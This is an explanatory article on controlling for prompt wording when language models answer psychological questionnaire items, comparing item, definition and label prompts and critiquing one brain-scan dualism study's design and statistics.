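# Controlling for prompt wording when testing language models with psychological items

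## Constructs, questionnaire items and how a language model answers them

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Psychologists and computer scientists now give the models questionnaires written for people, on personality, values or political attitudes, and treat the answers as measurements. But an answer can depend on the wording of the question as well as on the psychological attribute behind it. One way to separate the two effects is to ask again, replacing the full question with a short definition of the attribute or only its name. To follow such a comparison, readers need some vocabulary from psychological testing and some idea of how researchers get a number from a language model.

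### From a construct to a scale score

Nobody can observe conscientiousness directly. An observer sees that someone turns up on time and keeps a tidy desk, and infers the rest. Psychologists call an attribute of this sort a construct. To measure one they write items, which are single statements or questions with a fixed set of answers, and they group the items for one construct into a scale. (Confusingly, "scale" is also the usual word for the row of answer options, as in "five-point scale".)

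The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of more than 3,000 items and 250 scales. Its 50-item sample questionnaire covers the Big Five, the five broad traits that many personality psychologists use to describe people, with ten items for each. One conscientiousness item is "Am always prepared." The respondent rates how accurately the statement describes them, from 1 (Very Inaccurate) to 5 (Very Accurate), and that number is their score for the item.

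Another item for the same trait is "Leave my belongings around." Agreeing with it indicates lower conscientiousness, so the IPIP reverse-scores it, giving 5 for Very Inaccurate and 1 for Very Accurate. On a five-point scale, a reverse-scored item's score is 6 minus the raw answer. The scale score is the sum of all ten item scores, so for conscientiousness it ranges from 10 to 50. Six of the ten items are scored directly and four are reverse-scored. Someone who marks Very Accurate on all ten therefore gets 6 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 34, which is close to the midpoint of 30, so the reverse-scored items remove much of the effect of a response bias such as agreeing with everything.

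The details of presentation seem to matter little for human respondents. According to the IPIP site, users can reorder items or change the number of answer options with little effect on the results. Researchers should not assume that the same is true of language models.

### Getting an answer out of a model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, which is the text a user supplies, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two stages of training. A base model has only learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers usually then train it further, with human-written examples or human feedback, to produce an instruction-tuned model, which follows instructions.

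Whether a model is instruction-tuned affects how a researcher phrases the question. An instruction-tuned model will generally reply with one number when asked. A base model needs a text whose natural continuation is a number, so the prompt for base models in *The Personality Illusion* (2025) ends with the unfinished sentence "My rating is". *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 models and found stronger evidence of reliable and valid scores in the larger and instruction-tuned ones.

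The obvious way to get an answer is to let the model write one. The software normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. The same prompt may therefore return 4 on one occasion and 3 on the next, so researchers repeat it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each of 300 items to each of 25 models 30 times and used a model's mean answer as its score on the item.

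The alternative is to read the probabilities directly instead of drawing an answer. Suppose a prompt contains the item "Am always prepared", explains the five options and asks for a single number, and the model assigns the following (invented) probabilities to the next token.

| Next token | Probability | Rescaled to add up to 1 | Answer × rescaled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
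| 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| anything else | 0.20 | | |

A fifth of the probability is on tokens that are not answers, such as the "I" of "I think". The researcher discards these tokens and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum (0.80). The expected score is the weighted average of the five answers, $E=\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$, where $p_k$ is the rescaled probability of answer $k$. Here $E = 3.75$. For a reverse-scored item, the researcher would use $6-E$.

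Scoring the item by its most likely answer alone, which is 4, would discard information. If a reworded prompt changed the rescaled probabilities to 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.10, the most likely answer would still be 4, but the expected score would have dropped to 3.40. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), for example, a model answered on behalf of a fictitious 22-year-old Lithuanian employee. For an item about planning work so as to finish on time, it gave the five options probabilities of 0.01, 0.15, 0.53, 0.30 and 0.01. The expected score is 3.15, whereas the most likely answer is 3, which does not reflect the 30 per cent probability of "often".

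Many companies do not release their models' token probabilities; only 7 of the 25 models in the study by Contreras exposed them. Others release probabilities only for the most likely tokens, so a less likely answer option may have no reported probability. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, researchers need to read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning, as Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) did in *Survey Response Generation*.

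A more serious concern is that a model's likeliest first token may not match the answer it goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that this often happened with instruction-tuned models. Contreras reports a near-perfect correlation (.999) between averaged written answers and expected scores, but the two results are compatible. Contreras made the models reply in a fixed format, and the average of thirty draws from a distribution will be close to its expected value almost by definition. The mismatch arises when a model can begin with a preamble or a refusal, because its first token is then not yet an answer.

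Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of extracting a fixed-choice answer from a language model. Some used probabilities, some restricted the output, and some let the model answer in free text and then sort that text into the options. Across 32 million simulated survey answers, the method significantly changed how well the answers matched those of real respondents. A comparison of two wordings of a question therefore needs to use the same extraction method for both.

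The researcher must also decide how much of the questionnaire to show at once. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, a software package for such experiments, distinguish single-item presentation (each item in a fresh conversation), sequential presentation (one item after another in the same conversation) and a battery (all items in one prompt). A battery costs far less to run, but it lets the items affect one another. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, raised the number of personality items per prompt from 1 to 20, and GPT-4's trait scores moved towards the socially desirable end by 0.82 points on average. This is a very large shift, about 1.2 standard deviations of the human population, and it occurred without any change to the wording of the items.

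Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation can make a model's answers more consistent. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave the older GPT-3.5-Turbo a 120-item personality questionnaire three times, with the answer options in a different order each time. When each item was asked in a fresh conversation, the model's score was the same all three times on only 12 per cent of items. When earlier questions and answers stayed in view, the figure rose to 59 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model uses its previous answers as examples to follow. If so, much of the added consistency is not evidence of a stable trait. Fresh conversations are better for comparing wordings, because otherwise the first version and the model's answer to it can influence its answer to the second.

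### Three uses of the same items

A researcher can use the item "Leave my belongings around" in three different tasks and read the model's answer the same way in each. The researcher can ask the model how accurately the statement describes the model itself, and the result is then about the model. The researcher can also supply an interview with a person and ask how accurately the statement describes her, and the result is then about that person. Or the researcher can ask which of the five traits the statement expresses, and the result is then about the statement.

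Serapio-García and colleagues, like Contreras, asked models about themselves. Baihan Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had models judge people. Eleven models read 189 interviews and rated each interviewee on the eight items of a standard depression questionnaire, which the interviewees had also filled in. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), one model held twenty short conversations with each participant and a second estimated the participant's traits from the transcripts, for comparison with the person's own answers to a 50-item IPIP questionnaire. The fictitious Lithuanian employee also belongs here, since the model was predicting someone else's answer. So do questions about a category in general, such as how much conscientiousness matters in a nurse. The third use is classification. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026)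 used the same rescaling of probabilities for political attitude items and for sorting texts, with category labels in place of the answer options.

Wording matters in all three. Contreras wrote two kinds of item for the same behaviours, direct statements and short scenarios, and the two kinds ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders (mean correlation −.07). When Baihan Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of interviewees who screened positive for depression changed by a median of 21 percentage points. On classification, *From Prompts to Constructs* (Zhicheng Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research with language models, cites an experiment in which small changes to the prompt shifted the rate of one moral category by as much as 164 per cent of its baseline.

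The consequences of such a shift depend on how the model is used. A classifier that reacts to wording miscodes some texts, and a comparison with human coders will reveal the errors. A model's ratings of people can also be checked against outside data, in Baihan Lin's case the interviewees' own questionnaires. When a model describes itself, there is no comparable check, so a researcher who wants to say that the model *is* conscientious, in whatever sense a model can be, has to argue that the score measures conscientiousness.

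Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Zhicheng Lin stresses that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores, not to a questionnaire, so a scale's validity for people does not carry over to a language model. Internal consistency does not establish validity either. The scales that Contreras built had internal consistency coefficients of .93 and above, where 1 is the maximum, yet the models' self-descriptions correlated only .09 on average with human ratings of their behavior.

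### What an item carries besides its construct

Good items are concrete, so their wording also carries content unrelated to the trait. "Get chores done right away" measures conscientiousness through household chores, which a language model doesn't have. "Shirk my duties" sounds reproachful, which may be enough to make a model trained to be agreeable reject it. The fifth scale of the IPIP questionnaire is called Intellect/Imagination, and one of its items is "Have a vivid imagination", which comes close to naming the trait being measured. The items are also well known. The IPIP page lists all 50 with codes for their traits and scoring directions, and a model may well have seen that page, or one of many like it, in training, a problem known as contamination.

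An answer to any of these items could depend on the construct, or on the chores, the reproach, the echo or the memory of a web page. Linguistic overhead is the wording in a prompt beyond what is needed to identify the construct, together with whatever that wording suggests to the model. Serapio-García and colleagues divide a prompt into a preamble that introduces the task, the item, and a postamble that lists the answer options. Any of these parts can contain overhead, but a researcher can keep the preamble and postamble fixed, change only the middle from an item prompt to a definition prompt or a label prompt, and see whether the answer changes.

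Some researchers drop the questionnaire altogether. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares questionnaire scores with the probabilities that a model assigns to possible replies in realistic scenarios. A more modest control is to replace the item with the name of the trait, but this can change what is being measured. "Get chores done right away" is about promptness, which is part of conscientiousness, while the bare word "conscientiousness" leaves the model to fill in what the trait includes. If the model's answer changes when the word replaces the item, the mention of chores may have affected the original answer, or the model may now be answering about a somewhat different construct.

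## How the three kinds of prompt are built and compared

To compare an item, a definition and a name, a researcher needs one question that makes sense with all three. It could read: "How accurately does this description fit you? Answer with one number from 1 (Very Inaccurate) to 5 (Very Accurate)." The item, definition or name follows the question and is the only part of the prompt that changes.

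| Prompt | Description |
|---|---|
| Item prompt | I am always prepared. |
| Definition prompt | Conscientiousness: efficient and organized versus sloppy and careless. |
| Label prompt | Conscientiousness. |

The item is the IPIP's "Am always prepared" with a subject added. The definition comes from *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (2022), which sums up each Big Five trait in a line of this kind. At four words, the item is shorter than the definition, so the three levels are not simply three lengths. (A full scale of ten items is of course much longer.)

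No standard protocol includes these three levels. Researchers have mostly compared two at a time, as in the experiments on mind–body dualism that removed the item but kept the category.

An item prompt should not mention the construct, because the model could then respond to the name and ignore the item. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) uses the term "construct-free" for prompts that contain the official item text and the response scale but no construct names or definitions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, also withheld the construct labels. The item itself can still reveal the name. For AI-written questionnaires, *What Reaches Expert Review?* (2026) has a template that bans the trait name and its obvious derivatives from every item. The same ban would suit definitions, since defining conscientiousness as "being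 conscientious about one's work" is circular.

### What changes besides length

Replacing the item with a definition or a name alters at least seven other properties of the text.

| Property | Item | Definition | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | One behaviour | A general tendency | Nothing specific |
| Grammatical person | "I" | None | None |
| Polarity | One direction per item, both across the scale | Both ends in one line | High end only |
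| Evaluative tone | Varies from item to item | Praise and blame together | Approving |
| Vocabulary | Everyday | Everyday, plus the technical name | Technical |
| Ambiguity | Prepared for what? | Narrower | The model's own reading |
| Distinct stimuli per construct | Ten | Usually one | One |

Polarity can badly distort the comparison. A model that answers 5 to everything scores 5 on the label prompt but averages only 3.4 on the ten IPIP items for conscientiousness, because four of them are reverse-scored. This 1.6-point gap is entirely response bias, but it could be mistaken for a large effect of removing the items. A researcher can avoid this by comparing the label with the directly scored items only, or by adding an opposite label such as "carelessness" and reverse-scoring it. With the definition prompt, the problem is that the model has to work out which end of "efficient and organized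 versus sloppy and careless" a 5 endorses.

Tone varies between constructs as well as between levels. *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* notes that neuroticism, unlike the other four traits, has a negative connotation. Cutting the text down to the trait's name may therefore lower the neuroticism score and raise the other four.

Counting stimuli is harder than it appears from the table. The definition above contains four adjectives, and a model has to cover all of them in one answer. Questionnaire items can have the same fault. About half the items in the current version of the Big Five Inventory, a widely used personality questionnaire, combine two similar descriptions.

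Even light editing tends to change more than one thing. *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022) turned "Am always prepared" into "I am {blank} prepared", adding a subject and removing a strong adverb. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* describes a survey revision that cut each item from two sentences to one and also made it gender-neutral. Nobody could tell from the old and new scores alone which of those two edits mattered.

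The same difficulty arose in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), which compared casual prompts with formal ones that resembled a survey record. The researchers did not attribute the effects to the formal style alone, because the item wording also differed between the two. For example, one formal prompt presented a question about confidence as a statement to agree with. In a second batch, they held the layout, third-person perspective and survey items constant but still varied the introduction, field labels, item introduction and answer instruction.

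A raw difference between an item prompt and a label prompt is the sum of several effects, some unrelated to the amount of text.

### Conditions that separate the changes

Researchers can remove much of the confusion by treating the name and the definition as separate parts of the prompt and adding an invented name, such as "torvelness", as a third option.

| | Without a definition | With a definition |
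|---|---|---|
| No name | None given. | Efficient and organized versus sloppy and careless. |
| Invented name | Torvelness. | Torvelness: efficient and organized versus sloppy and careless. |
| Real name | Conscientiousness. | Conscientiousness: efficient and organized versus sloppy and careless. |

The right-hand column isolates what the name adds once the model has a definition. If "Conscientiousness" and "Torvelness" get the same score with the same definition, the label prior contributes little, whereas a difference means the real name has an effect. A prompt with the definition but no name checks whether a strange word at the start disturbs the answer. Invented words can also have associations (the ending "-ness" suggests a quality), so it is safer to use several.

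In the left-hand column, the prompt with no construct shows the model's default answer. If a model answers 4 when it has nothing to rate, its answer of 4 for conscientiousness gives the researcher very little information. The invented name on its own is a slightly better baseline because it gives the model a noun to rate.

To control separately for length, the researcher can pad the label prompt with seven empty words to match the seven-word definition: "Conscientiousness: this is the description you should rate." If the padded and bare labels get the same score and the definition gets a different one, length does not explain the difference. But filler is never quite neutral. Zhicheng Lin (2026) warns in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that models infer a whole context from small cues. For example, a model that reads that a product costs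 $8 instead of $5 may infer that competitors' prices have risen too. Testing two or three different fillers would show whether the filler's wording affects the score.

Each level also needs several wordings. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), a good model for this, used five versions of one extraversion item, including "Is talkative", "Has a lot to say" and "Is often chatting". It also varied three other parts of the prompt in five ways each, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts for one item and one persona. Having every combination let the researchers change one part while holding the rest constant.

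*Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and merged the answers into one distribution per question. Merging gives a steadier estimate for the question, but comparing levels requires the separate results. If paraphrases of one item differ by half a point, a half-point difference between the item and the label is no larger than the variation from rewording alone.

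A comparison of levels deliberately holds the construct constant and changes the words, which is the reverse of Zhicheng Lin's general advice to experimenters to "manipulate theory, not wording". But Lin also recommends crossing the change of interest with changes that should not matter, such as the format of the answer options. Here that means using the same set of formats at all three levels. Otherwise a format that appears only with the label prompts could produce the whole effect.

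### Precedents in questionnaires for people

Psychologists compared short and full versions of their questions long before language models existed. In the study of personality, researchers in the lexical tradition start from the adjectives a language has for describing people, while those in the questionnaire tradition write statements to fit an existing theory. Serapio-García and colleagues gave models a measure from each tradition, the Big Five Inventory (lexical) and a 300-item IPIP questionnaire.

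An adjective list is close to a set of label prompts. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) scored 100 trait adjectives by the log-probabilities that a model gave them. "Introverted" and "introspective" were correlated, although they belong to different Big Five traits. The researchers suggest that one adjective may reflect several underlying factors, or that the five traits overlap. People also have trouble with bare adjectives and rate them more consistently when given a definition or elaboration, which is why the Big Five Inventory expands its adjectives into short phrases.

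Research on values offers a closer parallel. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, compares four questionnaires that he built on one theory. The Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) lists value names with a brief explanation in brackets, and respondents rate the importance of each as a guiding principle in their lives. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them. For hedonism, Schwartz's article contains all three levels ready-made:

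- the name, "hedonism"
- the definition, "Pleasure and sensuous gratification for oneself"
- a portrait item, "It is important to her to have a good time"

Schwartz explains that the abstract format assumes people have consciously articulated values they can report, while the portraits assume only that people can recognise their values in someone else. The latest PVQ has 57 items, as many as the SVS, and its scales for the ten basic values are more reliable (an average coefficient of .77 against .61). This favours concrete items for people, but only weakly, because the figures come from different samples.

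In *Measuring Values in Environmental Research*, Bouman, Steg and Kiers (2018) gave each participant both formats, with 53 Dutch adults in one study and 155 secondary school students in another. They rewrote the SVS items for four values as portraits, trying to keep the content the same. For example, "PROTECTING THE ENVIRONMENT (preserving nature)" became "It is important to [him/her] to protect the environment."

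Across the values, scores from the two formats correlated between .65 and .79. Because the scales are not perfectly reliable, the maximum possible correlation is roughly $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reliabilities of the two scales. With the reliabilities that Bouman and colleagues report, the maximum ranges from about .66 to .88, depending on the value, and every observed correlation is at least about 90 per cent of its maximum. The two formats therefore rank people in nearly the same order. Single items agreed less well, with correlations as low as .31, so a comparison that relies on one item per value could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

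This design has three limitations. The SVS and PVQ have different response scales, and Bouman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the scale from the effect of the wording. A correlation across people cannot be used to detect a uniform shift, because it would stay the same if everyone scored a point higher on the portraits. The SVS also always explains its value names, so the design compares definitions with items and does not include bare labels.

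### What researchers have done with the formats in language models

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *ValueCompass*, tested models such as GPT-4o-mini with both value formats, SVS and PVQ. They asked about each of 56 values with eight prompts, which combined two versions of each of three parts of the question, including the format. They then averaged the eight scores.

Averaging is reasonable if the format is a nuisance, but it removes the information needed to compare levels. On their scale from −2 to 2, a model that rated "Authority" at 2 in one format and −2 in the other would average 0, the same as a model that was neutral in both. Since their design crossed the three parts, they could have estimated the effect of the format from answers they already had.

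*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) is a guide for researchers who use models to estimate properties of words, such as familiarity. It suggests trying a short prompt ("Rate the familiarity with {Word} on a scale from 1 to 7") and a longer one that defines familiarity, and keeping the short one if there is no difference. The test for each prompt is how well its estimates correlate with human ratings.

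In their own test on 2,545 English words, the short prompt did worst, but it isn't clear that the missing definition was the cause. The longer prompt also told the model to answer as a native speaker, explained the ends of the scale and asked twice for only a number, while the short one said only "Return a number." With the short prompt, the model often wrote additional text before its estimate, so the weaker format instruction may be part of the cause. Their criterion also can't be used when a model describes itself.

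Attempts to give a model a personality come closest to comparing all three levels. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) included three such methods as baselines: a sentence naming the trait ("You are a/an X person"), three words typical of the trait, and a set of descriptive phrases. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) made a similar comparison and found that one model, Mixtral-8x7B, went from 2.14 to 5 on extraversion with either keywords or a full description. The researchers suspect that a single sentence naming a trait is too abstract to affect a model's scores much. However, these experiments tell the model what to be and then measure the result with a full questionnaire. They test how well a name or description steers a model, which may differ from how the model answers when the trait name is itself the question.

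### A score model and an invented example

Suppose a researcher tests three constructs at three levels, using five wordings for each of the nine combinations (five items, five definitions, or five ways of presenting the name), and collects 20 answers to each wording. The means after any necessary reverse-scoring are below, with their distances from the column mean in brackets.

| Construct | Item | Definition | Label |
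|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 3.9 (+0.8) | 4.2 (+0.8) | 4.6 (+1.2) |
| Extraversion | 3.1 (0.0) | 3.4 (0.0) | 3.4 (0.0) |
| Neuroticism | 2.3 (−0.8) | 2.6 (−0.8) | 2.2 (−1.2) |
| Mean | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A simple model splits each individual answer into parts:

$$y_{cljr}=\mu+\alpha_c+\beta_l+(\alpha\beta)_{cl}+w_{clj}+e_{cljr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_c$ is how far construct $c$ lies above or below it, and $\beta_l$ is how much level $l$ raises or lowers all constructs together. The interaction $(\alpha\beta)_{cl}$ is the additional effect of level $l$ on construct $c$. The last two terms are the effect of wording $j$ and the random variation of answer $r$.

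Going from items to definitions raises every score by 0.3, a uniform shift that belongs in $\beta_l$. Going from definitions to labels raises conscientiousness by 0.4 and lowers neuroticism by 0.4, which widens the gap between them from 1.6 to 2.4. This second change is an interaction. It leaves the mean at 3.4, so a researcher who looked only at the averages would wrongly report that removing the definition had no effect.

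For most purposes the interaction matters more than a uniform shift, which can come from response bias and does not change comparisons between constructs. Value researchers routinely remove the shift. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave models the 57-item PVQ and centred the scores by subtracting the average of all the answers in a conversation from each value's score. For human respondents, *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* offers the alternative of keeping the raw scores and including each person's average as a control variable in the analysis. The centred scores, in brackets in the table, are identical for items and definitions, but the interaction remains in the label column.

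An interaction means that the model's profile depends on which kind of prompt the researcher uses. This model appears far more conscientious than neurotic when tested with the labels, but the difference is smaller with the items. A uniform shift matters if the claim is about an absolute level, for example that the model scores above the midpoint on extraversion. The model's score is above the midpoint with the definitions (3.4) but only barely with the items (3.1).

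Interactions can also be artifacts of the scale's limits, which researchers should check for. A construct that already scores 4.9 on a five-point scale cannot rise by 0.3, so a shift that would otherwise be uniform looks uneven near the ends of the scale.

### Repeated answers and claims of no difference

The 100 answers in each cell of the example are not independent. Twenty answers to one prompt show how much the model varies on that prompt, not how it would respond to another wording. Lin calls analysing such answers as though they came from independent participants pseudoreplication, and treats the prompt condition as the unit of analysis in a study of prompt variation within one model. Conde and colleagues leave open how to analyse 100 responses to the same stimulus, and note that a single response from a model may be more like an average over several people than like one person's answer.

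With $J$ wordings and $R$ answers to each, the standard error of a cell's mean is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{JR}}$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation between wordings and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation between answers to one wording. Suppose these are 0.3 and 0.6. The same 100 answers then give very different precision:

| Wordings | Answers to each | Standard error |
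|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.09 |

A researcher who used one wording and treated the 100 answers as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.06, which is five times too small. Lin suggests that researchers can repeat a questionnaire until the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean score is within ±0.2 on a five-point scale. This rule is sensible for random variation between runs, but a researcher using a single prompt would meet it here after about 35 answers, without reducing the uncertainty about wording.

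Lin also provides code for a regression with separate random effects for sessions and items. In the present design, where every answer comes from a fresh conversation, the equivalent formula in R is `score ~ construct * level + (1 | wording)`. The `*` includes both main effects and their interaction, and the last term groups answers to the same wording.

The hardest result to establish is that a level makes no difference. A significance test may fail to find a difference because there is too little data. To claim equivalence, the researcher has to choose a margin before collecting the data, the largest difference that would not change the conclusion, and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely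 inside the margin. Conde and colleagues come close to setting such a margin when they give an increase of .05 in the correlation with human ratings as an example of a gain that would justify a longer prompt.

In the invented example, the gap between conscientiousness and neuroticism is 1.6 for both items and definitions, so the estimated change is zero. The change is calculated from four cells, each with a standard error of 0.15, so its own standard error is about 0.29 and its 90 per cent interval runs from −0.48 to +0.48. If the equivalence margin is 0.3, the test fails because the data are compatible with a change of nearly half a point. The researcher can't claim that items and definitions are equivalent, even though the two estimated gaps are identical. The change from definitions to labels is 0.8, and its 95 per cent interval, from about 0.2 to 1.4, excludes zero.

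Collecting more answers to the same wordings would not be enough to establish equivalence, because even an unlimited number would only narrow the interval to ±0.44. With 20 answers per wording, it would take at least 13 wordings per cell to bring the interval inside ±0.3. Treating all the answers as independent would give an interval of ±0.22, and the researcher would claim an equivalence that the data don't support.

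The example also contains nine such comparisons (three pairs of constructs times three pairs of levels), so one could look striking by chance. Lin advises naming one or a few main comparisons in advance, correcting for their number, and labelling the rest as exploratory.

Finding thirteen wordings for a construct's name is hard, though it is easy for an item. Replacing "conscientiousness" with "diligence", for example, may change the construct, because the two words don't mean quite the same thing. The researcher can instead vary the question around the name, and use the same set of questions at all three levels so that their general effects cancel out. This still leaves only one name per construct, and the only way to get more names is to add constructs. An experiment with three constructs can therefore support a conclusion about those three names, but hardly about names in general.

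## Experiments that removed the item and kept the category

Many people think of the mind as separate from the body, which psychologists call intuitive dualism. This leads them to expect that emotions and actions are more likely than thoughts to show up on a brain scan. Berent and Sansiveri (2024), in *Davinci the Dualist*, tested whether a language model's responses would show the same pattern. They wanted to know whether dualism can be learned from experience alone or needs some innate knowledge, which a language model lacks. They do not claim that the model has beliefs about minds or bodies.

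To find out what the models were responding to, they also removed the individual traits from their questions and kept only the category word, such as "thought". OpenAI has since retired both models, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the design and its faults are still instructive.

### Five ways to ask about a brain scan

Berent and Sansiveri used 80 psychological traits. Forty were thoughts, such as distinguishing right from wrong, and forty were emotions or actions, such as anger or squatting down. They presented each trait to the model in a separate query that ended with an instruction to answer only yes or no. The score was the probability of "yes", rescaled against "no", so 0.5 means the two answers were equally likely.

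Version 1, the fullest prompt, has three sentences: a statement of a trait ("John can distinguish between right and wrong"), a hypothetical scan of John's brain while he is having "this thought", and a question about whether "this thought" will show up. For emotions and actions, the category word changes to match. A model could therefore answer from the word "thought" alone, without using the trait. To test this, the other four versions remove either the trait or the category word.

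| Version | Opens with the trait? | What John is doing in the scanner | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | having this thought | Will this thought show up in his brain scan? |
| 2 | No | having this thought | Will this thought show up in his brain scan? |
| 3 | No | having a thought | Will a thought show up in his brain scan? |
| 4 | Yes | doing so | Will distinguishing between right and wrong show up in his brain scan? |
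| 5 | Yes | (no such sentence) | Will this show up in an fMRI brain scan? |

Versions 2 and 3 are the controls. Both are label prompts, which keep the category but drop the sentence that introduces the trait, as the article states and the wording confirms. Another sentence in the article mistakenly describes them as containing the trait without the category. Versions 4 and 5 are item prompts, and Version 1 is an item prompt with the label added.

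### What GPT-3 did with the category alone

The older of the two models, davinci, belongs to the GPT-3 family and is a base model. Its scores are below, with two human samples for comparison. (Berent and Sansiveri calculated the gaps before rounding.)

| Version | Thoughts | Emotions and actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: trait and category | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 2: category only, "this" | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
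| 3: category only, "a" | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 4: trait only, restated | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 5: trait only, "this" | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| People, earlier wording | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| People, Version 5 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

The category word alone reproduced between two-thirds and just over three-quarters of the gap in Version 1. The traits alone produced a much smaller gap, which was not statistically significant in Version 4. This justifies the worry that most of the effect in Version 1 could have come from a single word.

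Berent and Sansiveri don't treat this as a failure. They conclude that the category is enough to produce the effect, and that GPT-3 associates thoughts with the brain less strongly than it does emotions and actions. That is a fair reading of the controls, but a narrower result than Version 1 seems to offer. The controls suggest that the model was mostly repeating its response to "thought", so the forty different thoughts probably don't count as forty separate pieces of evidence.

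The 20 people who read Version 5, which has no category word, showed a gap of 0.25, about six times GPT-3's on the same prompt. They must have worked out that distinguishing right from wrong is a different kind of thing from squatting down. No human group saw the controls, however, so nobody knows how people would have answered about "a thought" in general. The other human sample is a looser comparison because its participants read about the brain scan only once, at the start, rather than with every trait. Its origin is also unclear, because the article takes its figures from earlier published research, while the preprint, Berent and Sansiveri (2023), attributes the same figures to 30 newly recruited participants.

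The versions differ in more than the trait and the category. Version 5 also drops the sentence about scanning John, and GPT-3's scores were higher on it than on Version 1, by 0.14 for thoughts and 0.09 for other traits. These shifts are as large as any of the gaps between trait types. The study did not include a prompt with neither a trait nor a category ("Will anything show up in his brain scan?"), which would have shown the model's default answer.

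GPT-3 may not have understood the questions very well either. In a pretest, Berent and Sansiveri used the three-sentence format for simple sums, such as whether John's answer to one plus one would be two. GPT-3 scored 0.52 on these yes-or-no questions, about what guessing would give. Berent and Sansiveri cite their pretests as evidence that the models could tell whether a question called for "yes" or "no", but the arithmetic result is evidence against this for GPT-3. A gap of 0.09 around a score near 0.5 is better described as a small difference in word association than as a judgement about the brain.

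### Forty copies of the same prompt

The article's statistics make the control results look far more certain than they are. For thoughts in Versions 2 and 3, it reports standard errors of 0.00 and effect sizes (Cohen's $d$) of 156 and 155. Psychologists usually call a $d$ of 0.8 large.

Part of the problem is an arithmetic error. To compare a mean with chance, $d$ should be the distance from 0.5 divided by the standard deviation, but the published values match the distance from zero divided by the standard deviation. The error is visible in the human answers to Version 5, which appear in the tables for both models. For emotions and actions, the same answers have a $d$ of 3.87 in one table and 0.56 in the other. The column labelled as the standard error also changes, from 0.15 to 0.02, because the first table contains standard deviations.

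Dividing the reported $t$ statistics by $\sqrt{40}$ gives the correct $d$, which is −0.28 for Version 2 and −4.41 for Version 3. The Version 3 value is enormous even though the mean, 0.49, is only 0.01 below chance, because the responses barely varied. With the trait removed, all forty prompts about thoughts have the same wording, so the model, run at temperature 0, gave almost the same probabilities each time. The remaining standard deviation, about 0.003, is probably numerical noise, since (as the article acknowledges) temperature 0 does not make the model fully deterministic.

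Dividing by a number that small can turn even a small difference into a large $t$ statistic. The gap is smaller in Version 2 than in Version 1, but its $t$ statistic is −23.40, compared with −8.70. The larger statistic shows only that the model answers a particular sentence consistently. Testing how it would respond to "an idea" or "a belief" would require independent stimuli. When Berent and Sansiveri ran the same controls on the newer model, the answers varied too little for a test, so the table has "NA" in place of the $t$ statistics.

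The scores for emotions and actions vary slightly more in the controls, presumably because those traits have more than one category word. In Version 3 their standard deviation is 0.05. If there were two words with twenty prompts each, their scores would be about 0.10 apart, at roughly 0.50 and 0.60. The lower score would be almost the same as the 0.49 for "a thought", and nearly all of the gap would come from the other word. This can't be checked from the article's tables, which give only the combined mean.

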